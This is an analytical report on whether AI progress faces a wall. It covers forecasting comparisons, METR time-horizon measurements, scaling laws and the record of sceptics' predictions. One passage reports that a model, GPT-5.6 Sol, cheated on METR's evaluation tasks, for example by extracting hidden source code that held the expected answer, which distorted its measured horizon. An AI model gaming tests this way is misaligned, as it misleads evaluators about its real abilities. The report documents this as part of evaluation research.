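To compare people with AI, Metaculus has ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots, which can't see the professionals' answers. The bot team is made up of the ten bots that did best on other questions. Metaculus pools each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

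| Season | Bot team's average score per question | Statistically clear win for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The gap was widest in mid-2025 and had almost closed by the next comparison. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer difference was far too small to show that the professionals were really ahead. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

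A second test produced a similar result. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on prediction-market questions, many of which concern one-off events.

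That comparison has two weaknesses. The superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. The systems also had the market's current price, which already reflects many people's judgement. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark did worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A program that copied the price would have done well. This doesn't affect the Metaculus result, which is the stronger of the two.

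Robert de Neufville, an experienced forecaster, wrote in 2025 that the best models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He withdrew that view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He had doubted that models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but their solutions to open mathematical problems changed his mind. He now works with a company that makes forecasting bots.

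A model can therefore develop good judgement even when its answers can only be checked later. But forecasting is easier to practise than strategy. Developers have years of settled questions to test their systems on, and they learn what happened whatever the forecast was. A company that chooses one strategy never finds out how another would have turned out. Forecasters are also given their questions, whereas much of a strategist's skill is noticing which questions matter.

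### Whether AI research could supply what is missing

In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. That December, he still thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. Some people expected an automated AI researcher to solve the problem sooner, but Patel found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's basic learning ability could solve it.

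By 13 November 2026 he had reversed this judgement. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. He had also come to see AI research as largely checkable, since a company can measure whether a change makes training more efficient or a model more capable. The evaluation organisation METR had spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks there was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI.

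Patel quotes an objection by the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability. He adds that the ability matters less in AI research, where companies want methods that work and don't much care about theory.

He still holds the same view of what models lack. On 24 November he said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium problems "but it can't be my video editor", and that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. His new forecast requires only that a system with this weakness can help invent a successor without it. If that happened, the old method would still have had a limit, which researchers would have overcome by changing the method, as they did with the perceptron.

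The weakest part of Patel's case is measurement. One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work in building general AI lies in turning vague goals into scores that a system can't cheat. Patel suggested several tests, including how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game and whether one trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. These would be good tests, but none measures whether a system can learn an employer's taste over six months.

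Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful about the pace. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Faster progress would require AI to keep finding much better ways to use a fixed amount of computing power and real-world data, and Erdil thinks there is little evidence for that. This argument is about limited resources, not a kind of task that AI can never do. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects superhuman engineering within a few years, which will make experiments much easier but won't make the models "dramatically different in nature".

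### Work that text can't carry

Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the data itself is the problem. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers language models a dead end and left Meta to develop world models, systems that predict what will happen in the physical world and how their own actions will affect it.

LeCun supports this with a calculation reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) ("Yann LeCun: AI trained only on text will never reach human-level intelligence"). A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or up to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about two megabytes a second through the eyes, which comes to 115 terabytes. By this count, a small child has taken in as much data as the largest models, nearly all of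 it about the physical world.

The figures don't support his conclusion very well. One moment of vision is much like the next, so most of those bytes add little. Children blind from birth get none of this visual data and still develop ordinary human intelligence, though they learn about the world through touch and hearing. If raw bytes did matter, the calculation would also count against Sutskever's claim that children learn from less data than models do.

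LeCun's practical evidence is better. In October he conceded that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) ("'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun: the next generation of AI must understand the real world"). But no robot can do a new job without being trained for it, and no car can drive itself everywhere, while a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice.

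The restriction to text matters here. At LeCun's figure of two megabytes a second, a system that received everything the eyes see as three-byte tokens would need almost 700,000 tokens a second and would fill a million-token window in a second and a half. But a person who could perceive the road only through text would crash too, so the limit comes from the input, not from how the system processes it. Developers can add cameras and a network that compresses the images, as they have with many current models, though the result is no longer purely text-based.

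Adding a camera may not be enough. Patel pointed out in December 2025 that people can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little practice, and do useful work with them. The hardware is therefore good enough, but the robots lack a system that learns as quickly as the human operator. Erdil expects AI-controlled robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027. If that happened without a huge amount of training on laundry, it would weaken LeCun's evidence.

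Mitchell's objection goes beyond the senses. People are curious, act on the world to find things out, and care about the consequences, while a language model has no body or desires of its own. She argues that this helps explain why models make such strange mistakes. She also warns against judging them by separate tasks, because a job requires someone to see how the tasks fit together and adapt when things change. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists, which supports her point about jobs, although hospitals also have legal and practical reasons to keep doctors. She doesn't name a text-based task that a system without a body or desires would be bound to fail.

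### Looking for a task that must fail

Patel's example of a video editor is the closest anyone has come to naming a class of problems AI cannot solve. The employer could compare edits by the AI and by a person, each after six months in the job, without knowing who made which. If models' edits were repeatedly judged worse, models would clearly be failing at something people do.

Work that requires learning on the job would not yet be a distinct class, because nobody has specified which jobs require it. Fixed weights can't absorb experience, which is a plausible reason for AI to fail at such work, but it doesn't make failure inevitable. Qiao and colleagues proved that fixed transformers with an external memory and simple tools can carry out any computation, including running a learning algorithm. A text-based agent could train a second network on the employer's past choices and consult it before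 every cut. No theorem rules this out, though it may be slow and the agent may do it badly.

Fixed weights certainly increase the computation needed to use what a model learns on the job. A skill stored in the weights is available in every forward pass, while a skill stored in notes must be reread each time. If notes on an employer's editorial preferences ran to 20,000 tokens and the model reread them for each of 500 decisions a day, it would process ten million tokens of notes a day.

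Tasks that are hard to check come closer to a class defined by an exact rule, because we can describe them without mentioning AI. But if nobody can mark a task, nobody can show that AI fails at it. The useful cases are tasks that take too much work to check thousands of times in training but can be checked once for a test. Forecasting used to look like one of these, but the bots caught up. A panel of experts could judge a hundred research proposals, half from people and half from AI, after five years, but the models would be long out of date by then.

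Continual learning would be quicker to test. An employer could give the same job to several newcomers and to an agent with fixed weights and unlimited notes, and have someone grade their work blind every month. The rate of improvement would matter, not the starting level. Critics would have good evidence that the method is bounded if the people kept improving but the agent stopped after a few weeks, however much memory it had, and bigger models stopped at about the same point. The test by Tablan and colleagues had four attempts at each task, far too few to tell whether this happens.

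## What "only harder" means, and how rising cost could still stop progress

As with the open problems in mathematics, calling AI's remaining failures "only harder" is circular unless difficulty is measured independently of the models' results. The most widely used measure is the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. By this measure, the claim would be false if models completed most ten-hour tasks but kept failing at certain two-minute ones.

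### Measuring difficulty in human time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's method, which uses 170 tasks, mostly in software, that a program can mark. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies to run much faster takes eight hours.

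The researchers then timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks. A task's length is the average time of the people who succeeded, and the researchers estimated it for the 21 tasks without timings. On tasks of a minute or more, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, so an "eight-hour task" takes a skilled professional about eight hours when they succeed.

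Each model attempted each task about eight times. The researchers fitted a curve to its results, using this formula for the probability p that it succeeds on a task of length t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and turns 0 into one half. Each model has its own fitted values of h and β. When t equals h, p = 0.5, so h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

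OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 110 minutes. Models' 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter, which for o3 means roughly 18 to 28 minutes. Because the success curve is symmetrical, o3 should also complete about one in five tasks that take around nine hours. A model therefore fails many tasks shorter than its 50 per cent horizon and completes some longer ones.

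Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50 per cent horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months. GPT-2's was two seconds and GPT-5's about three hours, so Understanding AI describes GPT-5 as completing tasks 5,400 times "harder". That ratio is correct for human time but may mislead about difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. A model therefore needs much less improvement to get from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours.

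The time a task takes people also doesn't always match how hard it is for AI. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), values human time as a way to compare very different tasks. But he notes that some simple problems about space or everyday physics are easy for people and hard for AI, while AI quickly does other things that would take people an extremely long time.

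*BRIDGE* (2026) instead rates tasks by how models perform on them, then converts the ratings to the time a person would need. This avoids timing people on every new test. But it can't settle whether the tasks AI fails are only harder, since a task would count as hard partly because models fail at it.

### Running out of long tasks

Time horizons are least reliable for the best models. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded its task set to 228 and more than doubled the number of tasks that take at least eight hours, but to only 31. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, just five take 16 hours or more. A few unusual tasks can therefore change the result a lot. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that the resulting uncertainty is often a factor of two in either direction. No task was longer than 30 hours, so any horizon above that was an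 extrapolation.

Cheating adds to the problem. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Metavert reports that Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR drops the affected runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

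On 20 November, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The leading models' horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. A plateau on the older tasks would have meant little, since a model that solves nearly all of them has little room to improve.

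### Failures that task length doesn't explain

Kwa and colleagues found that task length accounts for about 80 per cent of the variation between tasks in how often models succeed. A distinct class of tasks could account for some of the other 20 per cent. Such a class could also go unnoticed within a narrow range of lengths, because the 80 per cent figure depends heavily on including tasks from one second to 30 hours long. For tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes, Nguyen and Fithian found almost no relationship between length and success.

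Some of the unexplained variation comes from the human timings. On a set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Part of AI's apparent weakness is therefore unfamiliarity with the code, which also slows human newcomers.

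Researchers can look for a class of tasks AI cannot solve by comparing each task's success rate with the rate its length predicts, then checking what the tasks with the largest shortfalls have in common. Kwa and colleagues did something close to this when they scored their longer tasks on 16 factors that make real work messy, such as limited resources, novelty and surroundings that change during the task. Models did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. If messiness marked a boundary, success on messy tasks should have levelled off while success on tidy ones kept rising.

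Even the messy tasks were marked automatically, which real work rarely is. The November update included some tasks that people had to judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none of the models met Epoch's standard for an employee.

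AI companies see similarly uneven results. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports figures that OpenAI published in November. OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex programming tasks for inference (running trained models).

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. At 80 per cent success, horizons estimated from METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as the same models' horizons on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam's central estimates of the real-work horizons are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

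The 80 per cent standard is very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam also discusses. If 15 per cent of a company's tasks are impossible as stated, perhaps because a file is missing, an agent must succeed at 94 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall. But impossible tasks can't explain why METR's staff rejected every evaluation that the models designed.

A cluster of failures on judgement could mean that the models lack an ability, or that developers have trained them less on work that a program can't mark. If training is the cause, the gap between this work and tidy tasks of the same length should narrow as developers find ways to train on it. If the method itself is limited, the gap should persist in each new generation while models keep improving at the tidy tasks. To find out, METR and Epoch AI would have to repeat the same tests for several generations.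 OpenAI's internal figures do cover several months, and its 80 per cent horizon rose between June and October, though Naam stresses that it rose far more slowly than forecast.

### How a method can stall without a forbidden class

Even if there is no distinct class of problems that a method can't solve, the method can still stop improving because the next improvement costs too much. Developers measure progress in the first stage of training by the loss. For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and developers average it over a large amount of text. When the loss halves, a typical probability rises to its own square root, for example from 1/16 to 1/4.

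In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that the loss falls as a power of the resources used. For computing power C, the relationship is:

loss ∝ C^(−α)

Halving the loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much computing power, where α is the scaling exponent. If α is 0.1, that is 2¹⁰, or 1,024 times as much. Halving the loss of a $1 billion training run would then take a run that costs about $1 trillion, and halving it again would cost about a thousand times as much as that.

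Coveney and Succi (2025) base their argument in *The wall confronting large language models* on this arithmetic. They use 0.1 as a round figure for the exponent, which is generous because the exponents measured in 2020 were all lower. For comparison, they give the exponent for Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity from random samples.

| What increases | Exponent | Increase needed to halve the error or loss |
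|---|---|---|
| Samples in a Monte Carlo calculation | 0.5 | 4 times |
| Training data | 0.095 | About 1,500 times |
| Number of weights | 0.075 | About 10,000 times |
| Computing power | 0.05 | About 1 million times |

Coveney and Succi conclude that making language models reliable enough for science is "intractable by any reasonable measure". They suggest this is because the network turns well-behaved random inputs into outputs with much larger fluctuations, which may both let it learn so much and let its errors accumulate. They call this explanation likely but don't prove it.

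Coveney and Succi's main example is GPT-4.5, from early 2025. OpenAI relied on the model's size and did not add training in reasoning. Outsiders guessed that it had 5 to 10 trillion weights, and it cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o. It was better at writing and expressing empathy, but Coveney and Succi found no substantial gains in mathematics or science.

### How developers can change the curve

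The exponents describe the loss, which is a poor guide to how often a model gives wrong answers. Coveney and Succi acknowledge this, noting that pushing the loss below some threshold can even make the results worse. Part of the loss also comes from the unpredictability of text, since no solver could guess every next word. A later formula separates this part out:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. A and B are constants, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) gives a = 0.34 and b = 0.28 from the original 2022 fit, and 0.35 and 0.37 from a reanalysis. With these exponents, halving the part of the loss above E takes 7 to 8 times as many weights and roughly 7 to 12 times as much data. Training computation grows roughly with the product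 of the two, so it would have to increase about 50- to 90-fold, which is expensive but far less than a million-fold.

E remains no matter how large the model is. Majumdar (2026) argues in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that every task has a ceiling on reliability, set by how far the available context determines the right output. People face the same ceiling, which more context can raise unless the task itself is ambiguous.

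The exponents also apply only to training on existing text. GPT-4.5 is good evidence that this way of using computing power had become poor value, but not that other ways had. Two months after GPT-4.5, OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model that was much stronger at mathematics.

Reward training also has diminishing returns, since by Amodei's account each doubling of this training adds about the same amount to the score. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 essay, predicted that horizons would grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027, once reward training took up a sizable share of computing budgets. A developer can raise that share from 1 to 50 per cent, a fifty-fold increase, only once. After that, spending on reward training can grow only about as fast as the budget itself. The essay put horizon growth at about tenfold a year. In November, Faisal reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is the same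 rate, so the slowdown had not clearly begun by then.

METR also found no strong diminishing returns in AI research at Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

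Meanwhile, matching old results is getting cheaper. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold drop takes about 2.7 years. Some prices fell faster. In the less than 18 months after January 2025, the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents.

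These are the costs of running models to get scores that some model has already reached, so they don't show that setting a new record is getting cheaper. But lower running costs make further progress more affordable, because much of reward training is running the model to produce attempts.

### Data, chips and money in late 2026

Human-written text may be the hardest of these resources to increase. With an exponent of 0.28, halving the part of the loss that depends on data takes 12 times as much text. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens, the upper figure LeCun gives, would need about 360 trillion. *Will we run out of data?* (2024), by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, estimates that the stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens and that developers would be using all of it between 2026 and 2032. In Majumdar's theory, whichever is scarcer, data or model capacity,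 limits performance, so adding weights would not make up for missing text. Reward training gets around the shortage because models write their own attempts, but it works only where something can grade those attempts.

The supply of chips is still growing quickly. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier. But access is uneven. A US rule that took effect in November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

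Money could run short before chips do. Fortune reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments and $17 billion in quarterly revenue. At that rate, the commitments equal 13 years of revenue. Quarterly revenue had been $1.4 billion a year earlier, so growth might cover the commitments, but growth was slowing. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web. Heavy use of the best systems is also expensive. Udinmwen reports that some researchers run up bills of up to $23,000 a day for programming agents.

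If investors stopped covering such losses, training budgets could shrink, as NASA's did around the time of the moon landings.

### Telling the two limits apart

Over a short period, an error rate that keeps falling slowly can look almost the same as one that is approaching a floor. The table compares two invented cases. In the first, the error is C^(−0.1), where C is computing power, and it keeps falling toward zero as C grows. In the second, the error is 0.6 + 0.4C^(−0.3), and it never falls below 0.6.

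| Computing power | Error that keeps falling | Error with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.61 |

After a tenfold increase in compute, hardly any test could distinguish problems that are only harder for AI from problems it cannot solve. The difference is obvious after a thousandfold increase, but few developers can pay for that experiment.

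*Coupled Scaling* (2026) suggests other ways to find the cause of a wall. If longer training restores the earlier rate of improvement, the wall was a temporary bottleneck. If a different design does better with the same data, the old design was probably the cause. If several good designs level off at the same error, the cause is more likely to be noise in the data or a badly specified task.

Comparing developers would also help distinguish a shortage of resources from a limit of the method. A shortage affects the poorest developers first, as Moonshot expects, and a richer developer gets further with the same method. It also slows progress on many kinds of task at once, roughly in line with what they cost. A limit of the method would stop rich and poor developers at the same point and on the same class of tasks, while they continued to improve at other tasks that take people just as long.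 A tenfold fall in the price of computing power would restart progress stalled by a shortage, but wouldn't help with a class of tasks that the method can't solve.

If progress stops on work that depends on judgement, the cause could be either the method or the lack of a reliable score to train on, and cheaper chips would not help to determine which.

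## How predictions of a wall have fared since 2022

Every year since 2022, prominent people have forecast that language models would soon stop improving, or that they could never do some particular thing. Their record tests the theories behind the forecasts, because someone who understands what limits AI should be able to predict some of its failures.

### How to score a forecast

A fair score for a forecast depends on its full wording, including hedges, rather than the headline. It also requires a date and a description of what would have made the forecast right. Claims about AI's abilities need a separate score from claims about money. A forecast about one way of improving models, such as training larger ones on more text, doesn't cover other ways.

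The difficulty of a prediction matters as well as its correctness. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* grades one writer's detailed forecast of AI in the 2020s. It gives each prediction up to 2 points for correctness and separately rates its difficulty from 1 to 5. On such a scale, someone in 2022 would have earned little credit for predicting that chatbots would still make things up a year later.

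### Two forecasts from early 2022

LeCun made an unusually precise prediction on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. He said that no model trained on text, however powerful, would ever learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because he believed no text explained this. GPT-4 answered such questions easily when OpenAI released it in March 2023. LeCun's example was a poor one, but his broader view that text carries too little information about the physical world is still debated.

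Two months after LeCun's interview, Marcus published the best-known wall prediction, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), in the magazine Nautilus. He was more cautious in the text than in the title, writing that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He cited research on models larger than GPT-3, in which scaling had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also described giving GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person with a bad cold who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks the mixture and dies.

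GPT-4 arrived a year later and was much better at reasoning than earlier models. If scaling had run out on reasoning, GPT-4 should have been barely better. Reasoning models improved on it again from late 2024. Marcus's evidence from the game NetHack is also out of date. In a 2021 competition, a program built from hand-written rules beat the best neural networks by three to one. Marcus suspected this was because NetHack generates a new dungeon for every game, so a network can't memorise the board. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was working out the rules of games it had never seen.

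Other parts of the essay have held up. Marcus warned that the scaling laws were only observations and might not last, and GPT-4.5 later showed that making a model much larger could be poor value. He was right that AI had not replaced radiologists. He also argued that neural networks would need to work with symbolic programs, and today's systems rely on code interpreters and proof checkers. He did not describe the current arrangement, in which the models write most of the code themselves.

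The essay made Marcus unpopular. Marcus (2025) recalls in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wished for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". LeCun joked that cars with AI driving assistance weren't hitting walls either, but he now calls language models a dead end.

Marcus also published lists of questions that GPT models got wrong. Scott Alexander, quoted on the wiki page *Gary Marcus*, said that later versions soon got most of them right. Alexander had also given the questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73 per cent against GPT-3's 63. Nobody would conclude from her mistakes that she permanently lacked some mental faculty. The comparison suggests that a list of errors is weak evidence of a permanent limit, though it isn't conclusive, because a child and a model can get similar scores for different reasons.

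### Forecasts about scale in 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, The Information and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved less than the company had hoped. The same month, the investor Marc Andreessen said models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". The reports about Orion were accurate. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, which beat GPT-4o in mathematics and science but trailed o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model.

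Many people concluded that AI as a whole was stalling. In *Looking Back at 2024*, Battelle (2024) judged that his forecast from a year earlier, "The AI party takes a pause", had done well. His evidence included Wall Street Journal headlines about AI losing steam and OpenAI's next model running late. Headlines are a fair test of a forecast about public mood, but they don't reliably show what AI can do. Three days before Battelle's post, for example, OpenAI had announced o3 and its high scores on ARC.

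Marcus restated his case in February 2025, arguing mainly that "pure scaling", meaning more data and more chips, had failed to produce general intelligence. His example was Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which had used 15 times as much computing power as Grok 2. It still gave Marcus an account of an earthquake in Montana that never happened, and it couldn't label the parts of a bicycle. He was right about pure scaling, but by then the claim was easy to make. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had already said it was good to be sceptical about scaling laws, and the leading developers were moving to reasoning models.

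His forecast about reasoning models was riskier. He thought they were probably not enough to rescue generative AI, because developers had demonstrated them mainly on checkable tasks in mathematics and programming, and he expected them to work much less well in the open-ended real world. The forecast is partly right so far. Models still do badly at designing evaluations and at much other work that depends on judgement, but they now forecast as well as professional forecasters. He also didn't foresee how far the method would go in mathematics, where it was already working.

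Ruthenis (2025) published a more detailed forecast, *A Bear Case*, on the forum LessWrong that March. Ruthenis expected that no known way of improving AI would be enough to produce general intelligence. The forecast was that language models would become useful tools throughout the economy by the 2030s but would not replace people across broad areas of work, because, in Ruthenis's view, they go wrong on problems that require many connected inferences. Ruthenis thought someone would probably find a different approach, perhaps in the 2030s.

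*A Bear Case* forecasts a ceiling but not a sudden stop. It explicitly allows for continued progress from training on text, and Ruthenis admitted to not knowing the timing, so the main claim is still open. The reason behind it looks weaker than it did in 2025, since proofs of famous conjectures require very long chains of inference. A defender could answer that a proof checker catches errors in such a chain and that most jobs have nothing similar. Ruthenis would expect evidence like Patel's complaint that GPT-6 can't be his video editor.

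OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users were disappointed. Altman had raised expectations by comparing the model to a PhD-level expert. Several commentators took the modest improvement as a sign that progress was ending, and Cal Newport asked in The New Yorker what would follow if AI didn't get much better than this. The belief that AI wouldn't get much better was wrong, because the models of 2026 were far better than GPT-5.

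GPT-5 disappointed many people partly because they expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But OpenAI had released o3 only four months before GPT-5, and more frequent releases make each step look smaller even if the overall pace is the same. Over those four months, METR's time horizon for OpenAI's best model grew at least as fast as the long-run trend.

### An audit of one critic

Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and writes a newsletter with more than 80,000 subscribers, is among the most widely quoted AI sceptics. In 2026, the programmer Dan Luu checked Zitron's record in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without favouring right or wrong ones, and then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. Luu removed predictions that ChatGPT had misread, that nothing could refute, or that were almost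 certain to come true.

One prediction Luu left out was that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. A Reddit user had counted this against Zitron because OpenAI hadn't collapsed. Luu pointed out that OpenAI had raised the money, so the prediction was correct, but that the same prediction would be true of nearly any company that spends more than it earns.

Luu concluded that Zitron had been "wrong on roughly everything". According to Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?*, the documented failures run up to November 2025, and most later predictions are untestable or not yet due.

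The failed predictions concern both ability and money. In 2024, Zitron argued that developers had reduced hallucinations as far as they could, which would hold AI at its 2024 level. The same year, Luu had noticed that a model could already write passable programs if software ran it in a loop until the code passed its tests. Because retries can produce a working program without making the model less error-prone, Zitron's conclusion wouldn't have followed even if he had been right about hallucinations.

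Zitron called Google's target of 500 million Gemini users so unrealistic that the company's chief executive deserved to be fired. Gemini reached 750 million users by the target date. In a November 2024 talk, he described Meta as "kind of a dying company", but its revenue rose from $135 billion in 2023 to $201 billion in 2025. Tsai (2026), in *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions*, highlights another case from the audit. Zitron thought Cursor, which makes a programming tool, was dying and could not plausibly sell for even $10 billion, but it sold for $60 billion in 2026.

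Luu expects that the audit contains several errors and has already corrected one, about whether a vague forecast referred to GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. One person did the grading, and a team of independent graders would have been more reliable. But grading errors are unlikely to explain misses this large. Zitron was also repeatedly wrong about things he presented as beyond doubt, while someone who is 99.9 per cent sure of each prediction should be wrong about once in a thousand.

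The audit's findings don't generalise well to other critics. Luu names one with much sounder reasoning but a much smaller audience, and Pixel Envy similarly complains that the media keep inviting Zitron when better-qualified sceptics are available.

### Forecasts about money that are still open

Marcus has warned since August 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud. He predicted that OpenAI would lose its lead because every company was using similar techniques and data, and that price wars would leave little profit. The competition and price cuts he predicted have occurred. On 13 November 2026, Marcus argued that investors had finally noticed. Shares in Oracle had fallen 35 per cent in six months, and those in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had fallen 54 per cent. The perceived value of Anthropic had dropped by a quarter within weeks. He also wrote that the Claude 5.5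 models had reportedly cost $10 billion to develop.

He also admitted that high valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer than I expected". In February 2025 he had told readers to expect a major correction, "possibly soon", but nothing resembling one began for more than a year and a half. Zitron had been more exact, predicting that the bubble would burst no later than the second quarter of 2026. He was wrong, though arguably not by much.

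It isn't yet clear whether a bubble is bursting. Marcus links the fall in share prices to a change of leadership at Nvidia and to the midterm elections, so the fall isn't a clean measure of whether AI can pay for itself. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, which is evidence against a bubble. The strongest argument for one may be a reader's prediction, quoted by Tsai, that heavy users will move to cheaper open-weight models and the leading companies won't earn enough to meet their commitments. If those companies had to cut their training budgets by the end of 2027 because investors refused to fund them, Marcus would clearly have been right.

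Other financial claims are harder to test. Zitron recently told Vanity Fair that language models are "probably a $30 billion-a-year industry" once you remove "all of the insane financialization". OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in one quarter of 2026. But he didn't define financialization, so he could say that most of that revenue doesn't count.

A panel of 12 experts led by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford gave a more measured warning in the same month. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, summarises their report, the latest in a series that Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) publishes every five years. They credit scaling with the main advances since 2021, but think it is running short of new high-quality data and that computing for the largest models costs too much. They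 also conclude that "AI is not yet paying its way", because its effects don't show up in economic statistics or company returns.

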